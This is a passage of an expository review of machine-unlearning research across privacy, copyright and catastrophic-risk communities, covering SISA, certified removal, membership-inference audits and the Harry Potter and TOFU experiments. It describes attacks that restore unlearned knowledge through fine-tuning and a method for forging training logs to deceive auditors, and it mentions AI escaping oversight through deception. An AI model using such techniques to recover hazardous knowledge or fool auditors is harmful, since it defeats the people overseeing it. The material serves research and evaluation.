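# How unlearning, watermarking and red-teaming change meaning between privacy, copyright and catastrophic-risk research

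## Three research communities and how each judges a technique

Machine unlearning is a family of methods for removing something from an artificial intelligence (AI) model after training. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang coined the term in 2015. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) says that most of the early work responded to European privacy law, which lets people require companies to delete data about them. Other researchers then used the term for attempts to stop models from reproducing copyrighted books, or to remove knowledge that could help a person build a biological weapon. They kept the name but changed what they counted as success, whom they were defending against and how they tested the result. Watermarking (marking content so people can check its origin later) and red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses)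 have also moved between fields, but in different ways.

### Models, weights and systems

Most current AI models are neural networks, which link a very large number of simple units through connections of varying strength. The numbers that set these strengths are the model's weights. During training, a program feeds the model examples from a collection of text, images or sound, called the training data, and adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate that the main stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months of computation on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers can then train the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as radiological images, to make it better at a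 particular task. This is called fine-tuning.

A company can delete a customer's record from a database by erasing its row, but a model doesn't store each training example in one place. Each example shifts many weights slightly, and each weight carries the effects of many examples. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, explain that nobody can cleanly locate one document in the weights and cut it out. The company can instead remove the document from the training data and train a new model, but this costs roughly as much as training the old one. Much of the research on unlearning is a search for a cheaper method.

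The public rarely uses a model on its own. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software, which can include filters that block harmful requests or answers. A developer who wants to prevent unwanted output can attempt removal, which means eliminating the influence of chosen training data on the weights. The alternative is suppression, which means making the output less likely through further training or a filter, regardless of what the weights still encode.

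A filter helps only where the developer runs the system. Some companies release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and modify, as Meta has done with Llama and the Chinese company DeepSeek with R1. A person who downloads one can run it without a chat service's filters and fine-tune it to undo its safety training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes such releases as irreversible because the developer cannot recall the copies.

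### Three communities

Privacy researchers worry about harm to an identifiable person. A company may keep using her data after she objects, or a model may reveal something about her to a stranger. These researchers answer to data-protection law and its regulators. Their central text is Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right, with exceptions, to have companies erase their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often read the article as covering trained models as well as datasets, although Bogen and colleagues note that this reading is still debated. Privacy researchers publish at computer-security meetings such as the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, where Cao and Yang published, and at general machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML. Many of them prefer proofs, a preference they take from differential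 privacy, a mathematical framework that limits how much any one person's data can affect a result.

Copyright researchers worry about harm to authors, artists and publishers, whose work a model may copy and whose market its output may take. Courts ultimately decide whether a technique has worked. US copyright law protects original expression but not ideas or facts. A court considers whether the alleged copy is "substantially similar" to the original, a test nobody has reduced to a formula, and may still excuse the copying as fair use. Law professors and computer scientists write much of this literature together, publishing in law journals, at the Symposium on Computer Science and Law, and at workshops on generative AI and law held alongside the machine-learning conferences.

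Catastrophic-risk research is work on preventing AI from contributing to mass harm. A definition of dangerous "dual-use" models used by the NTIA, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, covers the main fears. Such a model might help non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, automatically find security holes for powerful cyberattacks, or escape human oversight through deception. There is usually no injured person who can bring a claim, because the aim is to act before the harm occurs. The researchers answer instead to governments and to frontier safety frameworks, documents in which AI companies commit to particular safeguards once their systems reach set thresholds. One version of OpenAI's framework, quoted by Bogen and colleagues, set its high-risk level partly by whether a model offered "meaningfully improved assistance" that would enable a person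 with introductory training in biology to create a CBRN threat. Researchers publish at the same machine-learning conferences, in journals such as *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and very often in preprints, company documents or government reports.

Each community is defined by how it judges work, and one researcher can belong to several. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* discusses copyright, privacy and safety in turn. It has more than thirty authors, including the copyright scholars Pamela Samuelson and Mark Lemley, the security and privacy researchers Vitaly Shmatikov and Nicolas Papernot, and Miles Brundage, the first author of a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI. Two of the authors have since moved to OpenAI and one to Anthropic.

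### One model, three requests

Suppose a company runs a chatbot on a language model it trained. A woman asks the company to make the model forget her phone number. A publisher asks the same for a novel, and a biosecurity agency for a body of virology papers.

The woman will be satisfied if the model is the same as it would be if the company had never trained on her number. The publisher will be satisfied if no user can get the chatbot to produce the novel's text or anything close enough to infringe. The agency will be satisfied if the model gives no real help to someone trying to make a dangerous virus, regardless of where the model got the relevant knowledge.

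Each of those sentences states a success criterion, the condition a technique must meet to count as having worked. A success criterion comes with a threat model, which describes who the adversary is, what access they have and what they want. It also comes with an evaluation norm, the tests and baselines that a research community expects a paper to report.

| Request | Typical threat model | Typical evaluation norm |
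|---|---|---|
| Phone number | An outsider who queries the model to learn the number, or to learn whether the training data included it | Comparison with a retraining baseline, the model that would result from training again without the number |
| Novel | A user who asks for passages, or a rights-holder's expert who is gathering evidence | Prompts that try to draw out passages, and a comparison of the answers with the book |
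| Virology papers | A person with hostile aims and some resources, who can alter the weights if they are public | Multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, before and after the treatment |

If the company takes the most thorough option and trains a new model without any of the disputed material, the woman gets what she asked for. But Bogen and colleagues note that a model that has learned general patterns about phone numbers may still be able to generate a particular number that was absent from its training data. The publisher gains less, because other copies and related works may have stayed in the training data, and the model can reproduce elements of the novel from those. The agency gains least, because the model can combine what remains in textbooks and ordinary biology papers, and a user can paste a deleted paper into the conversation and ask for an explanation. If the agency asks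 for wider deletions, they soon reach material that nobody wants to lose, such as a high-school chemistry curriculum, which contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules.

A filter on the chatbot may well satisfy the publisher but may not satisfy the woman, because her number still influences the weights and the company may have to keep a copy of it for the filter to recognise. For the agency, the filter's value depends almost entirely on who holds the weights. A good filter offers some protection while the model stays on the company's own servers, but none against someone who has downloaded the model and runs it without the filter.

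### Two ideas from the sociology of science

Scholars of science were studying how groups with different purposes work on a shared object well before research on machine unlearning began. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, examined the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, California. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence for theories about how the environment shapes evolution. He depended on amateur collectors, trappers, farmers, university administrators and a wealthy patron, Annie Alexander, who was committed to preserving specimens but had little interest in his theories. The museum still worked, and Star and Griesemer concluded that "consensus is not necessary for cooperation" as long as people have suitable things in common to work on.

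Star and Griesemer named these things boundary objects. A boundary object is flexible enough for each group to adapt to its own needs and robust enough to stay recognisable to all of them. Its structure is looser in common use than in each group's own work. California was an example. The collectors' maps of the state showed campsites and trails, while the biologists' maps showed ecological zones within the same outline. Besides shared outlines, they include orderly collections that anyone can draw on, deliberately vague abstractions such as the species, and standardised forms as types of boundary object.

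"Unlearning" looks like a boundary object of the vague, abstract type. In conversation, everyone can agree that it means making a model forget something, but each community defines it by a particular test. Returning to the concept of boundary objects in 2010, Star complained that other scholars had focused on this flexibility of meaning and neglected the rest of the model, especially the working arrangements that a shared object has to serve. Grinnell, for example, persuaded his collectors to record the habitat and time of capture in notebooks of a standard format, so that professionals could use amateurs' specimens as data. Unlearning research has much less of this kind of standardization. Triantafillou and colleagues complain of inappropriate metrics and baselines in comparisons between algorithms, which suggests that the communities share a word, and often the methods, but have no common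 form for recording what a method did.

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) is less hopeful about shared tools. It describes a "portability trap", in which people apply an algorithmic solution designed for one social setting to another and fail to see that it may mislead or do harm there. Computer scientists are prone to this because their training teaches them to prize code that works anywhere. Machine learning also encourages the habit by grouping problems by mathematical task. Predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, whether a borrower will default and whether an applicant will make a bad employee are all "binary classification", so a better algorithm for one looks like a better algorithm for the others.

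Their example comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied light bulbs and generators that French engineers had designed for a development project in West Africa. The equipment failed there. Its designers had assumed different standards for electrical connections and had not considered how villagers might share a generator or how people metered and paid for electricity. Akrich called such built-in assumptions about use a "script", and a script works only where the rest of the network is in place. Selbst and colleagues, writing about software meant to make fair decisions in matters such as hiring and bail, warned that labeling code "fair" encourages others to reuse it without checking whether the script still holds. The label "unlearned" carries a similar risk. A method designed to satisfy the woman with the phone number has a script in which nobody is trying to put the number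 back, but the biosecurity agency has to assume that somebody is trying to restore what was removed.

The museum case suggests that a loosely understood term can help people with different aims build something together, whereas Akrich's generators show what can happen when a tool is moved without the knowledge of its proper setting. Unlearning is a good case for examining which has happened, because all three communities have used the same name for it. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) names privacy, copyright and safety as the motivations that recur across surveys of the subject. In *The Term “Machine Unlearning” Is Overused in LLMs*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) find the term applied to privacy deletion, refusal of unsafe requests, copyright takedown and the updating of facts, with different metrics for different applications. Both they and Triantafillou's group now want to narrow or split the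 term. In *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?*, Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (2025) approach the subject from ethics and epistemology. They find it unclear whether the technical methods suit their intended purposes, even for privacy and copyright, the two cases on which they build their argument.

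## Unlearning as deletion of a person's data, 2015–2021

In *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015), Cao and Yang gave three reasons for making a system forget data: privacy, security and the correction of errors. Other researchers had shown that a model for choosing doses of the blood thinner warfarin could leak patients' genetic markers, and Cao and Yang expected people to want their data out of such models. The security reason was that an attacker can add false examples to a malware detector's training data to make it miss malware, and the operator then has to undo the damage. As an example of an error, a member of their lab kept getting news about the quiz show "Jeopardy!" after a friend searched for it on his laptop, even though he had deleted the search. Three of the four systems they tested were detectors of spam or malware, and only one, a recommendation engine,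 raised a privacy problem.

"Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning" (2015) judges unlearning by its timeliness and completeness. Timeliness is how much faster unlearning is than retraining. Completeness is the share of test inputs on which the unlearned system makes the same prediction, right or wrong, as a system retrained without the deleted data.

Cao and Yang's method builds the model from running totals instead of directly from the data. Suppose a spam filter has counted 1,000 spam messages, 400 of which contain the word "prize". To forget one of those 400, the operator subtracts one from each count, which changes the estimated probability of the word from 400/1,000 to 399/999. The result is identical to retraining, but the operator doesn't have to process the other messages again. For Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, the method cut the time to remove one example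 from over a day to under a second.

This is simple when the list of totals stays the same throughout training, but a neural network trains in many small steps, each of which depends on the previous ones. Cao and Yang suggested subtracting the record's contribution from the final state and resuming training from there. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) objected in *Machine Unlearning* that for deep networks there is no limit to how far the result can diverge from a retrained model.

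### Article 17 and the retraining baseline

In 2015 the legal pressure to delete personal data fell mainly on search engines. The European Union's highest court had recognised a "right to be forgotten" the year before, and Google had removed 171,183 links by October 2014. Article 17 of the GDPR, which created a broader right to erasure, took effect in May 2018 and soon became the standard motivation for papers on unlearning. Four years after Cao and Yang's paper, Bourtoule and colleagues set out to satisfy this right. They excluded the repair of sabotaged models from their study because it requires a weaker guarantee, that the model regains its accuracy.

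*Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) starts from an email that one of the team received from the UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records of half a million volunteers. Some participants had withdrawn and no longer wanted researchers to use their data. By then, researchers had trained thousands of classifiers on the collection.

Under their definition, a deletion method is exact if the models it produces have the same probability distribution as the models that the training algorithm would produce from the data without the deleted record. The definition compares distributions because training usually involves chance, for example in the starting weights and the order of the examples, so the same algorithm can produce many different models from the same data, some more probable than others. Bourtoule and colleagues used an equivalent definition. Retraining from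 scratch always satisfies it, so retraining is the baseline, and the difficulty is the amount of computation it requires.

The definition does not require secrecy. Ginart and colleagues point out that even an operation that publishes the whole dataset can support deletion, because after a request it would publish everything except the deleted record.

### Cheaper ways to retrain

Ginart and colleagues built two versions of k-means clustering in which deleting data takes little computation. K-means sorts data points into groups and represents each group by the average of its members.

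One version rounds each centre to the nearest point on a grid during training and saves the intermediate results. When a deletion request arrives, the program checks whether leaving out the record would have moved any centre to a different grid point, and retrains if so. One record rarely shifts a large average that far, so most deletions leave the model unchanged. The other version divides the data at random into many parts, clusters each part, and then clusters the resulting centres. A deletion then requires repeating the clustering only for the affected part and for the centres.

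Ginart and colleagues simulated 1,000 deletions on each of six datasets. The rounding method was 2 to 584 times faster than retraining after every request, and the dividing method was 13 to 71 times faster. In most cases the clusters fitted the data nearly as well as ordinary k-means, but on the smallest dataset the error was 16% higher with rounding and 44% higher with dividing.

Bourtoule and colleagues applied data division to neural networks. Their scheme, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), splits the data into shards and trains a separate network on each, without sharing information between networks. It combines the networks' predictions by vote. When a person asks for deletion, the company retrains only the network whose shard contained her record.

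With a million records in 20 shards, one deletion request requires retraining on 49,999 records, about one twentieth of the data. The company can reduce this somewhat further by training on each shard in slices and storing a copy of the weights before it adds each new slice. It then restarts from the last copy that predates the deleted record. The later the record's slice, the more retraining this avoids, though it avoids none if the record was in the first slice. With 50 slices, it avoids about a third of the retraining on average, so one request takes around 3.4% of the computation of a full retraining.

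The advantage shrinks when a company handles several requests together, because they usually fall in different shards. If K requests land at random among 20 shards, they affect 20 × (1 − 0.95^K) shards on average. Bourtoule and colleagues measured these results with 20 shards of 50 slices each:

| Data | Requests | Shards affected, on average | Speed-up over retraining | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
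| Purchase (shopping records) | 8 | 6.7 | 4.63× | Under 2 percentage points |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 18 | 12.1 | 2.45× | Under 2 percentage points |
| ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories) | 39 | 17.3 | 1.36× | 19.45 percentage points, counting an answer as right if it is among the top five guesses |

The accuracy loss on ImageNet comes from splitting the data. Each shard gets only about 64 examples of each category from the 1.28 million photographs, too few to train a strong network. Bourtoule and colleagues partly fixed this by starting each shard's network from a model already trained on public images. In a test with ten shards and a smaller set of photographs, this reduced the loss to about 4 points on the first guess and under 1 point on the top five. But SISA can't delete anything from the starting model, so the guarantee covers only the data the company adds afterwards.

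A company also has to choose SISA before it trains a model. Researchers still build on the scheme. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) adapts it to delete an entire class of data rather than one person's data.

### Accepting a small difference

Approximate unlearning starts from the finished model, adjusts its weights and accepts a result close to that of retraining. Researchers took their measure of closeness from differential privacy. In the version that Triantafillou and colleagues reproduce, S is the forget set, D∖S is the data that remains, and U is the unlearning algorithm. U achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set R of possible models, both of these hold:

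Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] + δ

Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ

No outcome may be much more or less likely after unlearning than after retraining. The number ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails. If both are zero, deletion is exact.

Suppose a retrained model would give a certain answer to a question 10% of the time. With ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so the unlearned model may give that answer at most about 11% of the time, plus δ. The second inequality sets a minimum of about 9%, if δ is negligible. With ε = 1, the maximum rises to about 27%, which is a much weaker guarantee.

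The guarantee also holds after someone alters the model, but only relative to a model retrained without the deleted record and altered in the same way. If someone later trains the unlearned model on the deleted record, it may well learn the record again. The retrained model would do the same, so this is not a failure under the definition.

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, showed how to prove such a guarantee for simple models. They first explain why it isn't enough for the weights to end up close to those of a retrained model. Imagine a model in which one weight responds to a single training record. Without that record the weight would be exactly zero. An approximate deletion that leaves it at 0.001 has barely changed the model's predictions, but anyone who inspects the weights can tell that the record was there. Their method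 therefore hides the remaining error in noise:

1. During training, the company adds a random term to the quantity that the model minimises, which shifts the final weights by an unpredictable amount.
2. When a request arrives, it calculates from the slope and curvature of the error how the weights would have differed without the record, and moves them there in one step, known as a Newton step.
3. It computes an upper limit on the error that this step leaves behind. The noise from training conceals errors up to a fixed budget.
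4. It adds up these limits over successive requests, and retrains from scratch once they exceed the budget.

Removing a record from a model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s took 0.04 seconds, while retraining the model took 15.6 seconds. The hardest records to remove were oddly shaped digits, whose details had affected the weights most. For a larger model that recognised scenes in photographs, Guo and colleagues could support over 10,000 removals at ε = 1, though accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%.

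The proof requires an error function with a single lowest point, which deep networks don't have. Guo and colleagues could use a deep network only to extract features for a simple final layer, and they had to train that network on public data or with differential privacy. Certified methods for ordinary deep networks came later and are still few.

### Membership inference as the usual test

Many approximate methods come with no proof that they work, so researchers usually test them with membership inference, which tries to tell whether a given example was in the training data. It works because models tend to assign higher probability to the correct answer on examples they were trained on. Commonly, the tester trains many models, half with the example and half without it, records the probability each assigns to the correct answer, and checks which group the target model resembles. After successful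 unlearning, a deleted example should look like one the model was never trained on.

The adversary is the outsider from the phone-number example, who only queries the model and sees its answers. If the model was trained on a clinic's patient records, just confirming that someone's record was among them could reveal an illness.

Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, turned the test into a measurement of ε. They set aside candidate batches of data, trained a model on a random half of them, and then had it unlearn that half. An auditor examined the unlearned model and guessed which batches it had been trained on, but could skip uncertain ones. The auditor also knew the starting weights and the order of the data, which made the test harsher than usual. If the auditor reliably scores above chance over many repetitions, the score gives a lower bound on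 the true ε.

Certified methods passed the audit, with very small bounds. Popular methods without proofs did badly, including training in reverse on the forget set to raise the model's error there, and further training on only the remaining data. Their bounds often exceeded 50 or 60. A guarantee at that level permits practically anything, since e^50 has 22 digits. The audit can disprove a claim of unlearning but can't prove one, because a better attack might succeed where this one fails.

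Deletion can also leak data. A person whose record was one of millions may become easier to identify because she asked for it to be deleted. Sarmasarkar and colleagues note that other researchers have compared a model before and after unlearning and used the difference to infer or even reconstruct the deleted examples.

### Deletion that leaves the answers unchanged

By the retraining standard, a model that has correctly unlearned a photograph may still recognise what it shows. If a company deletes one ordinary photograph of a cat, a retrained model will still recognise the cat because it has learned from thousands of others, and a correctly unlearned model should too. Triantafillou and colleagues contrast this with a photograph of a cat mislabelled "chair". A model can give that answer only if it has memorised the example, so retraining without it changes the output. Unlearning in this sense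 removes whatever the model learned only from the forget set.

If the company trained its model with differential privacy, it may not need to change the model to honour a deletion request. A training algorithm is differentially private if adding or removing any one record changes the probability of every outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. The original model is then already as close to a retrained one as ε-certified removal requires, so Guo and colleagues conclude that the company can delete only the stored record.

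Bourtoule and colleagues don't accept differential privacy as unlearning, because each record still has some influence, however small, and they hold that forgetting means no influence. Only ε = 0 would satisfy them, and a model trained that way could learn nothing from its data. They agree with those who do accept it on the mathematics, but disagree about what a person is entitled to when she asks for deletion. A proven limit on what anyone can learn about her seems enough for someone worried about exposure, but it would not satisfy someone who objects to a company profiting from her data at all.

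In practice, using differential privacy to avoid deletion work makes a model much less accurate. The guarantee weakens with each record removed, so a company that wants to cover ten deletions has to train with roughly a tenth of the ε it would use for one. Guo and colleagues tested this on photographs of house numbers. At an ε of about 0.1, a network trained entirely with differential privacy read only 22.7% of the digits correctly, compared with 71.2% for a network that used differential privacy in every layer but the last, which was built so that records could be removed from it.

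### Proving that deletion took place

All of this assumes the company does what it promises. Cao and Yang expected users to trust operators, who had legal and commercial reasons to comply, and Bourtoule and colleagues described the service provider as honest. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, treated the company as the adversary. It has received a deletion request, wants to keep its model unchanged, and must convince an inspector that it has complied. Hengrui Jia and Nicolas Papernot, two of the paper's four authors, had helped design SISA.

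They compare a trained model to a Lego castle built with bricks borrowed from friends. If two friends lent identical bricks and one wants his back, the builder can return a spare from the other friend and leave the castle intact. Nobody can tell from the castle whose brick is in it. Similarly, two different datasets can produce the same weights, so the weights alone can't show which dataset was used.

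An inspector might therefore ask for the training log, which lists the batch of examples used at each step and the weights before and after. The inspector can repeat any step and check that it produces the recorded weights, within a tolerance for small numerical differences between computers. Thudi and colleagues showed how to forge such a log. Each training step moves the weights by the average of the changes that the examples in a batch would produce separately, and different batches can have almost the same average. The company finds every step that used the deleted record, searches the rest of its data for a batch that would have moved the weights almost identically, and lists that batch in the log instead. The log then shows a plausible way to train the existing model without the deleted record, even though the model's weights are unchanged.

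In experiments with a small network for reading handwritten digits, they reproduced individual steps with an error below 0.0001, and near 0.000001 with suitably large batches. They concluded that the only checkable claim a company can make is that it ran a particular unlearning algorithm in a way outsiders can audit. This applies to certified removal as well, because a theorem about the Newton step protects people only if the company took that step.

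Later work has made forgery look harder. *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) proves that, under certain mathematical conditions, the data points that could stand in for a given record make up a vanishingly small share of all possible ones. A forger would need very unusual data, which an inspector could detect with statistical tests. The paper also cites experiments by Suliman and colleagues, in which forged batches usually left larger errors than the ordinary randomness of training. Detection therefore depends heavily on how tight an error tolerance the inspector can impose. These results weaken the claim that a log proves nothing, but they don't help an inspector who receives only the finished weights, because the checks require the company's log and training batches.

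Auditing therefore favours companies that prepare for it. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) finds that certified methods, replayed training records and cryptographic-style proofs from the provider fit best when "verification is designed into the model lifecycle", and suit a finished model much less well. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) uses a statistical test on outputs instead of a comparison with an unknown retrained model.

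The person who requested deletion may also want to check it herself, but this conflicts with the protection that membership inference is supposed to measure. A signal that confirms the company has deleted her record can also reveal to a stranger that the company once had it. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) tested eleven methods on language models and found none that at once removed the data, kept the model useful, resisted membership inference and gave the user evidence of deletion. The paper proposes building a trace into the model that auditors with internal access can detect but people who see only the answers cannot.

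## Unlearning and copyright, 2023–2025

A deletion request under privacy law usually concerns records that a company can list. A novel's content is harder to list, because a model trained on text from the web may have learned its sentences and characters from quotations, reviews and fan sites as well as from the book. By 2023 authors were suing AI companies over the use of their books, and retraining a large language model after every complaint would have been far too expensive. That October, Eldan and Russinovich (2023), two researchers at Microsoft, proposed an alternative in *Who's Harry Potter?*. They tried to make Llama 2, a chat model that Meta had trained using 184,000 hours of processor time, forget the Harry Potter novels with about one hour of further training.

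"Who's Harry Potter?" (2023) defined its goal as approximating a model trained on everything except the Harry Potter books, which is the retraining baseline from privacy research. It tested whether the model still seemed familiar with Harry Potter after unlearning, but didn't compare it with a model trained without the books.

### How the Harry Potter method works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. An obvious way to make it forget a text is to train it in reverse, lowering the probability of each token in that text, but Eldan and Russinovich got poor results from this. Most words in a novel have little to do with its story, so reverse training on "Hello. My name is Harry" mainly damages the model's ability to use the phrase "my name is". If the model has learned that Harry's best friends are Ron and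 Hermione, lowering the probability of "Ron" will eventually make "Hermione" the most likely answer.

They decided to give the model something else to say. For each position in the text, they estimated which token a model that had never read the books would have predicted:

1. They trained a copy of the model further on the books and on about a million tokens of synthetic discussions and encyclopaedia-style entries about them. This "reinforced" copy brings up Harry Potter without being asked. It continues "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione.
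2. They had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, list expressions peculiar to the books and suggest a generic substitute for each. The list grew to about 1,500 entries. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy" and "Quidditch" became "Skyball".
3. They put the substitutes into the text and recorded the original model's scores for the next token at each position.
4. Wherever the reinforced copy gave a token a higher score than this, they subtracted five times the difference. The token with the highest remaining score became the generic prediction.
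5. They fine-tuned the original model on the unaltered text, with the generic predictions as the correct answers.

In symbols, step 4 is v_generic = v_baseline − 5 × max(0, v_reinforced − v_baseline), where each v is a list of scores. With the substitutions alone, the model would have learned to call a character Harry and then have him introduce himself as Jon, so Eldan and Russinovich excluded later appearances of a replaced term from the training signal.

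Fine-tuning for 120 steps reduced the probability that the model would continue "Harry Potter studies" with "magic" from 22% to zero. When asked who Harry Potter was, the model described him as a British actor, writer and director. It said his best friends were a talking cat and a dragon.

Eldan and Russinovich measured success with 300 prompts that GPT-4 had written from passages in the Harry Potter books. They scored each answer for familiarity, giving names and details unique to the books five times the weight of general wizard themes. After unlearning, the average score fell from 0.290 to 0.007. GPT-4 had graded answers during development, but so inaccurately that the researchers checked the final model's answers by hand. Scores on standard tests of reasoning and general knowledge fell by less than three percentage points. Some knowledge of the books remained, including the insult "mudblood"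 and Hogwarts, which the model still listed among famous fictional schools. The researchers released the weights and invited others to look for more remaining knowledge.

### What later tests found

According to the survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), Shi and colleagues used membership inference to find parts of the Harry Potter books that the treated model still appeared to recognise. The survey suggested that resistance to a determined attacker might be too high a standard for so much text, and that performance on ordinary prompts might be a better measure. But ordinary prompts also drew out knowledge of the books. In *The Boy Who Survived*, Shostack (2024) asked the model ten questions on his home computer and got two explicit mentions of Harry Potter, though one answer attributed the series to Terry Pratchett. Another identified "he who shall not be named" as Voldemar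 Grunther. In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024), the model explained who Harry, Dumbledore and Snape were when questioned in Russian.

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran the most thorough test in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. On the original familiarity measure, the treated model scored 77% lower than Llama 2, and it stayed lower when they translated the prompts into Russian and Spanish. But they suspected that the measure favoured the method, because a model scores high on familiarity by producing Harry Potter terms, which the method trains it to avoid. They therefore added trivia questions, and the treated model did slightly better than Llama 2 on short-answer questions and nearly as well on questions with two choices. For easy questions, a simple classifier could read the right answer from the treated model's internal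 state as accurately as from Llama 2's. The treated model had also lost knowledge of related subjects, including English mythology.

Lynch and colleagues then fine-tuned the treated model on 8,000 sentences, about a tenth of the text of the books, which brought its familiarity close to the original model's. They were interested in unlearning partly as a way to remove harmful capabilities, and an attacker might use the same kind of fine-tuning to restore dangerous knowledge. This matters less to a publisher, because anyone who can run the attack already has a good part of the books. Most of these tests also looked for knowledge of the stories, such as the names of Harry's best friends, which a book review could provide. A publisher would want to know whether the model can reproduce a chapter.

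### TOFU and the invented authors

Nobody had a version of Llama 2 trained without the Harry Potter books, so it was unclear how well such a model would have answered questions about them. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by inventing the material to be forgotten. They had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. In a trial run, GPT-4 gave most of the authors birth years in the 1970s and filled their book titles with words like "echoes" and "whispers", so the researchers chose details such as birthplace, genre and parents' occupations in advance.

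TOFU fine-tuned a language model on profiles of 200 fictitious authors, then tested unlearning methods on removing 2, 10 or 20 of them. For comparison, it fine-tuned another copy of the original model on only the authors to be kept. This retraining baseline took little compute because it repeated only the last stage of training.

Maini and colleagues designed TOFU for privacy. They had in mind a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article, and considered it much less important for a model to forget celebrities and superheroes. Researchers have since used TOFU for language-model unlearning in general, and *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the "de facto testbed".

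Its main measure is the truth ratio:

R = (average probability of five false answers) ÷ (probability of a reworded true answer)

The calculation adjusts each probability for the length of the answer. One invented author, Carmen Montenegro, writes historical fiction, and a false answer says she writes romance. Suppose a model gives the true answer a probability of 0.4 and the false ones 0.1 on average. The ratio of false to true is 0.25, which suggests that the model still contains information about her genre even if it has been trained not to output it. Rewording the true answer matters because the model may have memorised the exact sentence from training.

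The researchers compute this ratio for every question in the forget set, once with the unlearned model and once with the baseline. They then compare the two sets of ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The p-value is called the "forget quality", and a value above 0.05 means that the test finds no significant difference between the models. The p-value depends on the number of questions as well as the gap. By Maini and colleagues' formula, a gap of 0.2 gives a p-value above 0.05 with 40 questions (two authors) but below 0.05 with 400 (20 authors), so scores for different forget sets are hard to compare.

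Maini and colleagues tried four methods, including reverse training and training the model to say that it doesn't know. None passed the test when the model had to forget just two authors. Some passed with larger forget sets, but the resulting models were nearly useless for anything else. Models began to produce gibberish after as few as two rounds of unlearning, and one answer about an author's future plans ended in "running running running". A model in this state assigns similarly low probabilities to true and false answers, so its truth ratios can match those of a model that was never trained on the facts. TOFU therefore also has a utility score, which combines results on the remaining invented authors, real authors and general knowledge.

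Later methods scored higher, and *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a forget quality of 0.99 on TOFU's two-author task. Its method trains a helper model to remember the unwanted material, then subtracts the helper's scores from the original model's during text generation. Yoon and colleagues class this kind of method as an external filter because the original weights don't change. A model can therefore score almost perfectly on TOFU while only suppressing the material, even though the test compares the result with a retrained model.

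### Measuring overlap with ROUGE

Many papers also report ROUGE, a family of scores for the overlap between two texts. The version used here, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. TOFU divides the length of this series by the length of the reference answer.

The ten-word reference answer about Montenegro is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". If a model answers "Carmen Montenegro writes in the genre of romance", seven words match in order, so the answer scores 0.7 despite getting the only important fact wrong. Llama 2 scored 0.364 on the TOFU questions before it was trained on anything about the invented authors, and 0.985 afterwards.

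A model that knows nothing about an author still scores well above zero because it repeats the name from the question, uses ordinary phrasing and sometimes guesses right. A score of zero usually means the model refuses to answer or produces nonsense, which a retrained model would not do. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* found that rival methods scored far below the retrained model on TOFU because most of their answers made no sense. Yoon and colleagues complain that several later papers use TOFU without the retrained model and treat failure to reproduce the answer as success.

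### MUSE and its six criteria

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) combines privacy and copyright criteria in one benchmark. Three criteria reflect the interests of the data's owner. The model should not continue a passage word for word (verbatim memorisation), answer questions about its content (knowledge memorisation) or reveal that the passage was in its training data (privacy leakage). The other three reflect the interests of the company, which wants to keep the model useful, remove large amounts of material and handle successive removal requests.

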